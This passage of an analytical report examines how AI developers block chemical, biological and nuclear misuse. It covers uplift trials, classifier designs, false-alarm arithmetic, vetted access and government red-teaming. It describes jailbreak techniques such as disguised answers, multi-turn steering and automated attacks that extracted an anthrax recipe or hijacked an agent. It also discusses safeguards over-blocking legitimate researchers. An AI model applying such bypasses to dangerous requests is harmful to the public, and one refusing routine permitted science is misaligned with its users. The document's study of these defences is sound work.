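Anthropic has run trials closer to the feared activity. It says participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and that one group had only the internet while another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that the 2025 version used groups of eight to ten people and that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. It lists no such trial for six other developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Zhang and colleagues write that Anthropic's trials found notable uplift, which contributed to the stricter safeguards on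 Claude Opus 4. The laboratory trials show why a written plan is still a long way from a weapon.

Later trials recruited people with more training. *Section 2*, a summary of the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, describes an exercise in which participants wrote virology protocols. They made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with the older Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol.

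For Mythos 5, Anthropic had ten chemists with doctorates each work on a plan involving a novel chemical agent. Seven used the model and three had only the internet. Overall uplift was moderate, and the plans looked plausible on paper but ran into problems of physics and scale that the model could not solve. A biological exercise had five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and someone skilled at using AI. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan.

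The most striking result came from a defensive task, protecting crops against an imagined engineered disease. Two of three teams of general biologists using Mythos 5 did better than all three teams that included specialists. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialists came out slightly ahead, though the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. With five or six teams in each exercise, the change in order could easily be due to chance. The more solid finding is that generalists came close to specialists both times.

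### What the results imply for blocking

The trials by Hong and colleagues and by Anthropic deliberately removed safeguards, so they measure the help that blocking might prevent but provide little evidence on whether blocking works. Zhang and colleagues left safeguards in place, and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to dual-use work. This is weak evidence that a real attacker would have found it as easy, because many of the tasks were exam-style questions rather than attack planning.

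The 5.2% and 6.6% don't show that refusals are unnecessary, because Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, supplied the materials, and warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* also objects that novices are the wrong people to study, because experts will gain dangerous abilities first. Anthropic's chemistry results fit this, since the model helped users more when they had more expertise. None of these trials compared trained scientists' lab work with and without a model, so nobody knows how much of the advantage on paper carries over to the lab.

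The laboratory results also make an uplift test harder to apply. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the clearest benefit was in cell culture, which biology students and drug companies do routinely. A developer that blocked whatever had helped novices most would therefore start with basic advice on growing cells. A sensible list of blocked answers would leave out that advice and concentrate on steps specific to weapons, even if the measured uplift on those steps is smaller or unknown.

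Automated tests are a cheaper substitute for human trials, but developers are running out of useful ones. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that models quickly reached top scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk. A test that every new model passes cannot help a regulator decide which models need stricter blocking.

### Capability thresholds and legal definitions

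Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then deploy, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whose absence now stops a well-resourced team from developing a novel weapon of this kind. Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached CB-1, partly because it cannot rule this out. It judged that Mythos 5 was close to CB-2 but had not reached it.

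It restricted biology on Fable 5 anyway. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* takes this as a sign that the real decisions happen before a model crosses a threshold, which seems fair, and proposes intermediate warning levels. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique of the decision on Mythos 5.1, asks for larger human trials and independent assessments. Both would matter more if a government relied on the same judgement.

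OpenAI rates GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 "High" for biological and chemical risk. The April 2025 version of its framework defines that level as giving novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021. Fixing the baseline at 2021 prevents it from rising as models improve. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 definitions include no baseline.

Statutes start from the harm. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act defines a catastrophic risk as one where a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One route it lists is expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, which covers all four classes of weapon, while Anthropic's thresholds cover two. The act excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model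 (a general-purpose AI system such as Fable 5). A developer could therefore defend an answer by pointing to a textbook, but not by arguing, as Anthropic did in June, that a rival's model gives the same answer.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is looser, with no minimum number of casualties. It covers models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors or increase the impact they could achieve. US criminal law forbids teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the lesson to be used for a violent federal crime, or knows that the student intends to use it for one. The same lesson can therefore be legal or criminal depending on what the teacher intends or knows.

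In practice, these definitions depend on each other. Anthropic has one compliance framework for the California act and the EU code, and it contains the same CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds, so the company applies the law largely through its own definitions. But the thresholds describe what a whole model can do, and the California act describes an outcome. A tester couldn't use either to decide whether a model should have produced a particular paragraph about a virus. The rules Anthropic writes to train its classifiers come closest to a standard for individual answers, and a regulator would have to adopt those or write its own.

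### A hantavirus question under each test

Suppose a county health officer is dealing with several cases of hantavirus, which people usually catch from rodents. The officer asks Fable 5 how long the virus stays infectious in mouse droppings in a closed cabin, and how cleaners should protect themselves. The purpose is plainly good, but someone who wanted to spread a virus might also want to know how long it survives outside a host.

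Under a topic test, whether this question is blocked depends on how it is labeled. Anthropic's August rules allow everyday health questions and block virology, and this question is both. A test based on detail would probably allow the cleaning advice but might block a precise table of survival times at different temperatures, which is the part the officer can't guess.

The answer adds almost nothing to what a search engine would find, because public-health agencies publish this guidance, so the officer should get it in full. The weaker-model test gives the same result. It also suggests that blocking the answer would do little damage, since Opus 5 could provide it instead.

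The two uplift comparisons can give different results once the officer asks a follow-up question. Suppose the officer uploads unpublished case records and asks which exposure best explains the cluster. No search engine can answer that, but Opus 5 might. A tester who measured only what the model adds to a web search would now flag the request, although explaining an outbreak does little to help anyone start one. The tester would also have to judge harm separately, which brings back the arguments about topic and detail.

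If the decision depends on who is asking, an officer the developer has vetted can get answers to both questions. An officer in a small county may never have applied for vetting, and would then be treated like an anonymous stranger.

The disagreement would matter under an order requiring that no known bypass remain. If someone found a phrasing that made Fable 5 answer the cabin question itself instead of passing it to Opus 5, a regulator using a strict virology rule could keep the model offline until Anthropic closed the bypass, but one who compared the answer with a web search would have no reason to object.

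## Building safeguards that resist bypasses

Once a developer has decided which answers to block, it has to keep people from getting around the blocks. Three measurements matter for any safeguard: the share of attacks it stops, the share of harmless requests it blocks by mistake, and the extra computing power it uses. Anthropic has published all three for its classifiers, so the trade-offs are easiest to see there, although the company is evaluating its own product.

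### Refusal training

After a model has learned from text, the developer trains it on examples of dangerous requests and rewards it for declining them. This training adds almost no computation to a conversation, because the model writes a refusal in place of an answer.

Refusal training alone is weak against a deliberate attack. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested versions of Claude with different safeguards on a sample of prompts from people trying to extract CBRN information. A version with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of the prompts, and a version with refusal training to about 14%, so the training stopped only about one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Both figures are low, probably because the attackers had been trying to beat a stricter system and had disguised their questions so heavily that even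 the model with no safety training rarely gave a harmful answer.

Anthropic also automatically generated 10,000 attacks, including many of the most effective ones then known. Refusal training alone blocked 14% of them, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the paper. The model was from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

Refusal training is also harder to fix than a separate classifier. Teaching a model to refuse one more kind of request can change how it responds to other requests, so the developer has to test the whole product again. The developer can replace a classifier without changing the model.

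### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic calls its written list of allowed and forbidden content a constitution. The version for chemical weapons, for example, allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes large numbers of requests and answers of both kinds. Software then translates and rewords these examples and recasts them in the style of known jailbreaks, and Anthropic uses them to train smaller models, called classifiers, to tell the two kinds apart. The allowed half of the list is essential because a classifier trained only on forbidden examples tends to block anything that resembles them. If a new threat appears, staff can edit the list and retrain the classifiers.

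The 2025 design had two classifiers. One checked the user's request, and the other monitored the answer as the model wrote it. After every token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system cut the answer off.

Anthropic tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 to anyone who could use a single technique to get answers to ten forbidden CBRN questions. About 183 people took part over two months, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unguarded model would give. None of the 113 reports included qualifying answers to all ten questions. Many of the better attempts exploited the marking scheme more than the classifiers, by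 making the question nearly harmless or by producing so much text that some of it matched the expected answer. One reported attempt seemed to succeed, but only because a software fault let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

The prototype was unusable, however, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic expanded the list of allowed content, reset the thresholds and switched to smaller classifiers. The new version let through 4.4% of the machine-generated attacks, compared with 86% for refusal training alone. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power.

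Those widely quoted figures are for a list that covers only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to the broader CBRN list, the system refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, more than four times as much. The larger number is a better guide to how much ordinary traffic would have been refused under a CBRN mandate at the time.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get a model guarded by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got through all eight in the first five days. Four of the 339 participants did so on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Participants spent about 3,700 hours on the contest in total. The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a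 real attacker could find out only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. Even so, under a rule that no known bypass may remain, the model would have had to go offline within a week of its release.

Partial success may not help an attacker much. The best participant in the earlier contest got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If building a weapon took ten steps, and an attacker had an independent 60% chance of a full answer at each, they would get all ten answers only about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). Sharma and colleagues present a more elaborate version of this model as an illustration, not an estimate. It leaves out attackers who can fill the gaps themselves, such as trained scientists.

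### Reading the conversation and the model's activations

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts from a weakness in the 2025 design, which checked requests and answers separately and so missed attacks in which each looked harmless on its own. An attacker could scatter a request among innocent material, or have the model disguise its answer.

Such disguises make the model less useful to the attacker. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%. Somebody who gets past the classifiers this way may receive bad advice, and a novice would struggle to notice. But the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's accuracy less.

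Anthropic first replaced the pair of classifiers with a single one that reads the answer together with the request. This roughly halved the rate at which attackers found serious bypasses, but it cost 50% more to run. The next version saved money by checking every exchange with a cheap classifier and sending only the suspicious ones, about a tenth, to an expensive one. The cheap classifier can often flag harmless exchanges by mistake because it only passes them on for a second check and never refuses anything itself.

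The last change was to use the model's own activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are values the probe learns in training, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. During training, Anthropic averages the totals over 16 tokens so that one odd word does not trigger the probe. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on one mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

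In the finished system, the probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores with nearly equal weight. The combination works better than two ordinary classifiers because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. This is one of the few cases where a developer has measured how closely two layers agree.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the four systems as follows. A bypass is serious if it gets a system to answer more than five of eight CBRN questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

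| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious bypasses found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, two separate classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

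The saving in computing is large and hard to dispute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4. The same post reports an 87% fall in refusals of harmless queries, from 0.38% in the original paper to 0.05%. Compared with the rebuilt 2025 design in the table, the fall is only about a third.

The gain in robustness is less certain. In about 1,736 hours of work on the final system, attackers found one serious bypass, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. But one bypass is very little data for estimating a rate. If the final system were no stronger than the 2025 design, and every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 198,000 attempts would still produce at most one bypass about 12% of the time.

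A paid contest can also miss jailbreaks. The contest for the third system in the table produced no universal jailbreak, but experts working outside it found several, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its own automated attacker had equalled or beaten the best human entry on all eight contest questions against each of three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers. The attacker took 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests had run for weeks or months. A safeguard's record against 1,700 hours of human effort is therefore no longer a good guide to how long it would last, although an outsider using such a tool would also have to avoid account suspension.

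OpenAI also uses two stages. Cunningham and colleagues describe the first as a fast classifier that decides only whether a conversation is about biology. A second model then checks the biology conversations for danger. This design may be harder to fool, since hiding the whole subject of a conversation is more difficult than hiding a bad motive. The second model also has to examine harmless conversations, such as biology students' homework questions, which takes more computing power but need not cause refusals.

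### The safety margin

A classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses the score at which to block. Lowering that threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. The safety margin is the range of scores between the threshold and the point where real danger begins.

The margin allows for the classifier's ordinary errors and also limits the harm from weak jailbreaks. If a trick makes any request look slightly more innocent than it is, requests that scored just above the threshold will get through, but with a wide margin those were probably harmless anyway. To reach dangerous material, an attacker needs a trick that lowers the score much more. This is why Anthropic could describe the Amazon finding as a bypass of the margin and not of the core safeguard.

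Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than for any earlier launch. The model was more capable, so each miss could do more harm. The wider margin also let the company launch before its biology classifier was precise. According to Anthropic, refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so it blocked almost all biology at launch and refined the classifier afterwards.

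This inconvenienced users. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, compared with the 0.05% of traffic that the probe-based system had flagged on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The difference is large, although the figures are not strictly comparable because a session can contain many requests and Fable 5's classifiers also cover cybersecurity and other subjects. The chat apps pass a blocked request to a weaker model. Software developers who connected to Fable 5 directly got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback.

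In August Anthropic rewrote the biology rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. Biology requests then fell back to the weaker model about 85% less often. It is hard to tell how much this weakened protection, because Anthropic's post gives no before-and-after figures for attacks. Anthropic says the new classifier is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones and still generally catches the latter, but the post's diagram also shows a narrower margin. If the improvement came entirely from telling requests apart better, the launch version had been blocking biology students unnecessarily, but if some of it came from the narrower margin, some weak jailbreaks that used to reach only harmless material may now reach more dangerous material.

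A strict mandate would push developers to block harmless requests along with dangerous ones. The quickest way to close a bypass is usually to block everything near it, as Anthropic did for routine coding in June. If developers are judged only on bypasses, they have no reason to narrow the block again.

### False alarms when attackers are rare

Even an excellent classifier produces mostly false alarms when very few users are attackers. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 20 are hostile, and its classifier flags 99% of the hostile conversations and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it catches about 20 hostile conversations and flags about 100,000 harmless ones, or roughly 5,000 false alarms for each true one.

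Halving the false-positive rate to 0.05% still leaves about 2,500 false alarms for each true one. For half of all flags to be correct, the developer would need a false-positive rate of about two in ten million.

A second check can greatly reduce false alarms. If another classifier had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, only about 100 of the harmless conversations would still be flagged, or about five false alarms for each true one. However, the two together would miss about twice as many hostile conversations as one alone. In practice the mistakes overlap, because both classifiers process the same text and flag the same innocent questions.

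These numbers matter less for blocking than for any action the developer takes after a block. Losing one answer, or getting it from a weaker model, is a small inconvenience. But no developer could suspend 100,000 accounts a day, or report them to the police, to stop 20 people. The classifier in the example also misses one hostile conversation every five days, or about 73 a year, so a regulator that allowed no misses would find the developer in breach almost immediately.

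The developer can better distinguish attackers from harmless users by counting flags per account instead of judging each conversation separately. If the classifier flags harmless users only by chance, fewer than 1 in 2,000 of them would be flagged two or more times in 30 conversations. An attacker working on a long project would be flagged repeatedly, but so would a virologist doing legitimate work.

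### Vetted access for scientists

Those scientists bear most of the burden of blocking. An average refusal rate doesn't show this, because a classifier that refuses one in 2,000 requests across all users may refuse a large share of a toxicologist's requests. Sharma and colleagues found that even their improved classifiers caused noticeably more false positives on chemistry questions.

In the best-known case, Claude's restrictions blocked CDC researchers during a hantavirus outbreak. The Next Web, citing the Wall Street Journal, does not say how long the block lasted, what the researchers had asked, or whether it delayed the outbreak response. The case is good evidence that the restrictions affect people with an urgent and legitimate need, but not that anyone came to harm. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges the same problem, saying that standard safeguards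 can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

Both companies respond by relaxing the blocks for users they have vetted. OpenAI does this through a programme for selected institutions that already have a service agreement, and considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things. In 2025 Anthropic vetted users by hand, checking whether the organisation was legitimate and followed Anthropic's policies, and how well it protected its information. Its current Life Sciences Verification Program relaxes only the biology safeguards. In September 2026 the programme had only its first participants. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists could apply to use the company's most capable biology model.

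Vetting matters even more for specialised biological models, which cannot refuse a request because of the user's intent. Carter and Butchello (2026) apply vetting to such tools in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*.

Vetted access lets a developer keep strict blocks on the public model without losing the model's medical benefits. But a stolen login from an approved laboratory may be more useful to an attacker than a universal jailbreak, because it gives normal, undisguised answers and doesn't require discovering a technique. The safeguard therefore also depends on the security of the approved laboratories and on the developer's records of which traffic it has exempted.

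A regulator would need to check that safeguards are switched on everywhere, as well as that they work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 risk report. The gap was less dangerous than it would have been in a public product, because contractors are a smaller group than the public and the company knows more about them. But it lasted eleven months, and testing the classifiers' resistance to attack would not have revealed it.

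### Account monitoring and stored conversations

Monitoring can catch misuse that the real-time layers miss, and banning an account can interrupt a long project, but the misuse is often caught too late. The Next Web reports that hundreds of people began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded the model. OpenAI banned the accounts, but experts who examined some of the conversations judged the information "dangerously accurate".

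Anthropic also removes users who repeatedly try to get past its safeguards, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. This makes attacks harder because each attempt puts the attacker's account at risk, but the effect is smaller if the attacker can easily open another.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of the cases involved a Fable or Mythos model. The stronger safeguards on those models may have deterred people, but Fable 5 was on sale for less than three months of the period, and the report does not include misuse that monitoring missed.

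Monitoring also depends on stored conversations, which Anthropic keeps for 30 days by default for its Mythos models. Storing them that long is uncomfortable for a drug company with trade secrets, yet 30 days may still be too short. If a weapons project takes weeks or months, as Anthropic assumes, the first answers might be deleted before later ones look suspicious.

Anthropic's new system for business customers runs automated monitoring inside the customer's own cloud. Anthropic explained in September that the customer, not Anthropic, carries out any human review by default. That is sensible if the suspect is one employee of a large hospital, but much less reassuring if the customer is a front company or a laboratory whose director is the suspect. The arrangement would also complicate a government mandate, since an investigator trying to learn whether anyone had used a bypass might have to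 ask thousands of customers.

### Data filtering and the question of permanence

Few of these layers are permanent. Refusal training and classifiers rely on examples, and an attacker can always look for something unlike them. A probe is fitted to one model's activations, so the developer has to train another for the next model. Vetting and monitoring work only as long as someone pays staff to do them.

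Classifiers, vetting and monitoring also depend on the developer controlling the computers that run the model. Anthropic thinks a well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unguarded biological abilities, for example by stealing its weights. None of these three safeguards would protect a stolen copy. The copy would keep its refusal training, but the thief could remove that with further training.

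Removing dangerous material from the training data is the closest thing to a permanent safeguard. Before training, the developer runs a classifier over its documents and drops those that score as dangerous. This is a one-time expense that adds nothing to the cost of later conversations. If the filter works, no prompt can extract the missing information, and someone who steals the weights does not get it either, which no other layer ensures.

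Like any classifier, the filter misses documents if it is too loose and removes virology that doctors need if it is too strict. Nobody can check trillions of words by hand to find what it missed. Mistakes are also harder to correct than in a classifier that runs beside the model. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology block in about two months by retraining the classifier, but restoring knowledge that a filter had removed would mean training the model further or starting again.

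Filtering also makes vetted access harder. Because Fable and Mythos share one model, Anthropic can sell approved scientists access to biology capabilities without training a separate model for them. If it filtered out the dangerous biology, those scientists would lose it too, unless the company trained a second, unfiltered model, which would need all the other safeguards and protection from theft.

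A model can recover information that was filtered out. A user can paste in a scientific paper, or a model with web access can look one up, and a model that is good at biology may be able to interpret it. More seriously, a capable model may be able to infer what the filter removed. For example, deleting a few dangerous papers would probably not have stopped Mythos-class models from predicting changes to a virus's outer shell, because that ability seems to come from general competence in biology.

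Filtering is therefore likely to work best for specific facts with little civilian use, such as the recipe for a particular nerve agent. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much developers already do this. Anthropic mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods" in describing its training data for Fable 5 but does not specify what they remove.

A government could require developers to filter the training data of future models, and this might be worthwhile for removing recipes. But a model's skill at explaining failed experiments is probably the greater danger. That skill comes from the same ordinary biology that makes the model useful in medicine, so a developer could not filter it out without giving up much of the reason for building the model.

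## Testing by governments and outside red teams

Most published figures on safeguards come from the companies that sell the models. A regulator enforcing a mandate would want someone else to attack a repaired model before its re-release, and would then have to interpret the result. Government institutes, auditors, security firms and nonprofits have all attacked recent models. Depending on the test, the same company's safeguards have failed within hours or not at all.

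### How a safeguard test is run

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025 by the British government's testing institute, UK AISI, sets out five steps for a developer: state what its safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards it plans to use, gather evidence that they work, plan regular retests, and then decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. Testers attack the safeguards in the third step, but the results mean little unless the developer has done the first step well.

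A good requirement states whom it should stop and the assumptions behind it. For example, testers could check the claim that a biology graduate with one ordinary account will not get usable help within 200 hours, because the claim specifies whom to recruit, what access to give them and when to stop.

The budget can be a number of hours, attempts or accounts, or an amount of computing power. Testers and the developer also have to agree on how much inside help the testers get. UK AISI got a great deal of it when it began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, the company's internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off account bans. Testers find more weaknesses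 in the same time with this help, but the time they take can't be used to estimate how long a criminal would need.

The attack usually combines people and software. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four UK AISI experts asking a chatbot, which the newspaper agreed not to name, how to make anthrax. The chatbot declined. The experts then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and the chatbot eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe.

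Testers still have to check whether the model's answer is correct, because a detailed recipe can be wrong. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI first assesses how much forbidden behaviour a jailbreak unlocks and then whether the model performs worse while jailbroken, so a jailbreak that ruins the model's answers counts for less. In biology, testers can't simply try out the instructions. They need either experts, who are slow and expensive, or an AI grader, which may miss the same plausible mistakes that a novice would.

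Testing ends with a report. UK AISI recommends that developers share their justification with outside reviewers and publish a version, which may be redacted. Redaction is necessary because a description of a working bypass also serves as instructions for using it, but redaction leaves most readers unable to check the finding.

Outside testing can also find faults that have little to do with the model. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports in 2025, and some described configuration errors that let harmful material enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. Testing the model or its classifiers alone would have missed these errors.

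### The nuclear classifier

Secrecy makes it especially hard for private testers to check AI models for nuclear weapons information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that President Biden had issued a memorandum the previous month calling on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings. Anthropic was already working with the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the US nuclear stockpile. NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment.

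They then drew up a list of risk indicators, signs that separate a conversation about building a weapon from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it, and Anthropic turned it into a classifier. Anthropic had to protect its users' data and NNSA had to protect its secrets, so they could not simply test the classifier on real conversations. Anthropic used examples from NNSA to generate artificial prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and NNSA checked that the classifier labeled them correctly.

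On 21 August 2025, Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the classifier's accuracy as 96%. According to Anthropic, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were about weapons, which leaves roughly 80 harmless ones. With no false positives among 80 prompts, the true false-positive rate could still be almost 4%, which is far too high for a service with millions of users.

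The classifier did produce false positives once it was running on a share of real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about those events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classed them as harmless.

The 94.8% figure also calls for caution because Anthropic says its artificial prompts were clear examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. It therefore measures how well the classifier recognises weapons questions that nobody has tried very hard to hide. There is a little evidence on less cooperative users. The classifier caught deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running, but the company doesn't say how many.

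Still, Anthropic could hardly have built this alone. NNSA contributed knowledge that the company was not allowed to have. It also provided legal protection, since a private researcher who got a model to reveal a real design detail might be holding secret information and could not safely ask a colleague whether it was correct. The weakest part of the arrangement was its independence, because Anthropic built the classifier, generated the test and ran it, and NNSA checked the answers.

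Much of the dangerous information in biology is in published papers, so in that field governments probably contribute most by providing independent attackers with time and access. Rishi Sunak, who founded UK AISI as prime minister, told the New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". But companies still define much of what is tested. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's policies defined what counted as biological misuse.

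Companies can also decline to have their models tested. UK AISI has no regulatory power and receives no information about how developers train their leading models. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. A US order would presumably rely on CAISI, with help from agencies such as the NSA, which reportedly reviewed Fable 5. The New York Times put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $10 million. UK AISI had about 100 staff and £360 million of government backing, although that sum is not an annual budget.

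### How long experts take

UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it has tested. A pass-or-fail test would give every developer the same result, so the institute measures how long its experts need to find a jailbreak. The figures below come from UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) and from *State of Jailbreaks* by the head of its red team, Davies (2025).

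| What UK AISI compared | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, both on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, on other harmful topics and on biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The UK government called the change in the first row a "roughly 40-fold improvement". The arithmetic is right, but the figure rests on one test of each system. The experts used an already public jailbreak against the earlier system but had to invent their own against the later one, which accounts for part of the increase. If somebody published the new jailbreak, the time for everybody else could drop back to minutes until the developer fixed it.

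The improvement still matters. A novice can copy a public jailbreak but probably can't invent a new one, and UK AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts. The time the experts needed also doesn't reflect the risk of getting caught. Towards the end of its work with OpenAI, UK AISI triggered many moderation flags while developing attacks that could beat the whole system. If bans had been switched on, an ordinary attacker would probably have lost the account before finding an attack that worked.

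Differences in robustness between models seem to come mostly from how much work developers put in. In data from a public attack competition, differences in general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. A more capable model can even be easier to attack, for example if it understands a language or code that the smaller model monitoring it does not. A regulator therefore couldn't assume that a new model is at least as safe as the one it replaces.

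It is unclear whether defenders have kept gaining since. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks "against the best defended systems", according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*. In May, the New York Times reported that Davies's team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* probably describes the same finding, a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. The institute's jailbreaks of Fable 5 in June took hours or days. None of these results includes a time for biological misuse that can be compared with the seven hours.

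Davies himself calls time "a pretty rough metric", and it is becoming less precise because an automated attack may take experts months to develop but almost none of their time to run. Davies also thinks the field is a long way from reliably stopping dedicated attackers, who improve their methods as defences improve.

CAISI's most fully described work with OpenAI concerned a different danger. In July 2025 its staff tested ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf, and found two previously unknown security flaws. At first they thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, and if they had stopped there, they could honestly have reported finding nothing exploitable. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the AI agent, and this attack succeeded about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computers the agent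 was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

### Tests by auditors, security firms and nonprofits

Without inside access, GAO covertly obtained attack plans from Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, each in under 12 hours. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that staff randomly assigned two of the platforms to a vehicle bomb scenario and two to an attack on the electricity grid. Staff checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, which is more than most testers do.

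Officials from the four companies generally told GAO that they would continue to improve the safety of their platforms. GAO labelled the platforms A to D in its results, so customers cannot tell which company planned what.

Researchers at Cisco, a network and security equipment company, tried to get 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI to answer questions about biological weapons, The Next Web reports, citing the Wall Street Journal. They steered each conversation gradually around the restrictions and got past the guardrails of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. Attack success rates ranged from 8% for the most resistant model to 88% for the least. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's AI threat research, concluded that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user.

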